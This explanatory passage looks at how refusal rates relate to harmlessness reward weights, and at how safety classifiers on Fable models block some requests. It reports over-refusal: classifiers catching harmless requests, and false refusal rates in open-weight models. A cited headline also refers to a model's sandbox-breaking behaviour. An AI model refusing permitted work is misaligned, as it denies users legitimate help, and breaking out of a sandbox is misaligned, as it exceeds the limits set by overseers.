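Readers cannot infer the harmlessness weight from a refusal rate, as the invented benign prompt from the theory shows. The ideal policy refuses that prompt 0.2% of the time with a harmlessness weight of 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.5, and equally often with a weight of 2 and a coefficient of 0.25. On the harmful prompt, the same two settings give refusal rates of 86% and over 99.9%. Adding the harmful prompt's rate distinguishes the settings only because the example fixes the starting policy and the score gaps, which system cards do not report.

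Safety classifiers, rather than the trained policy, block some requests. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, but Fable has stricter classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. These can block a request that Mythos would answer, even though the same rewards were used to train both. At the launch of the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

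Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November models. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. When a classifier blocks a request, another Claude model responds, so the user may still get an answer. Counting blocks as refusals would mix the classifiers' thresholds with the behaviour of two models.

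Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have published some of the missing details. Meta's Llama 2 paper reported false refusal rates at six levels of safety data, and the Qwen3Guard report gave the exact reward penalties for unsafe responses and refusals. Neither varied the relative weight of a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward while holding everything else fixed. Mu and colleagues came closer by changing the scale of a reward tenfold, but that reward covered needless refusals and style as well as harm.
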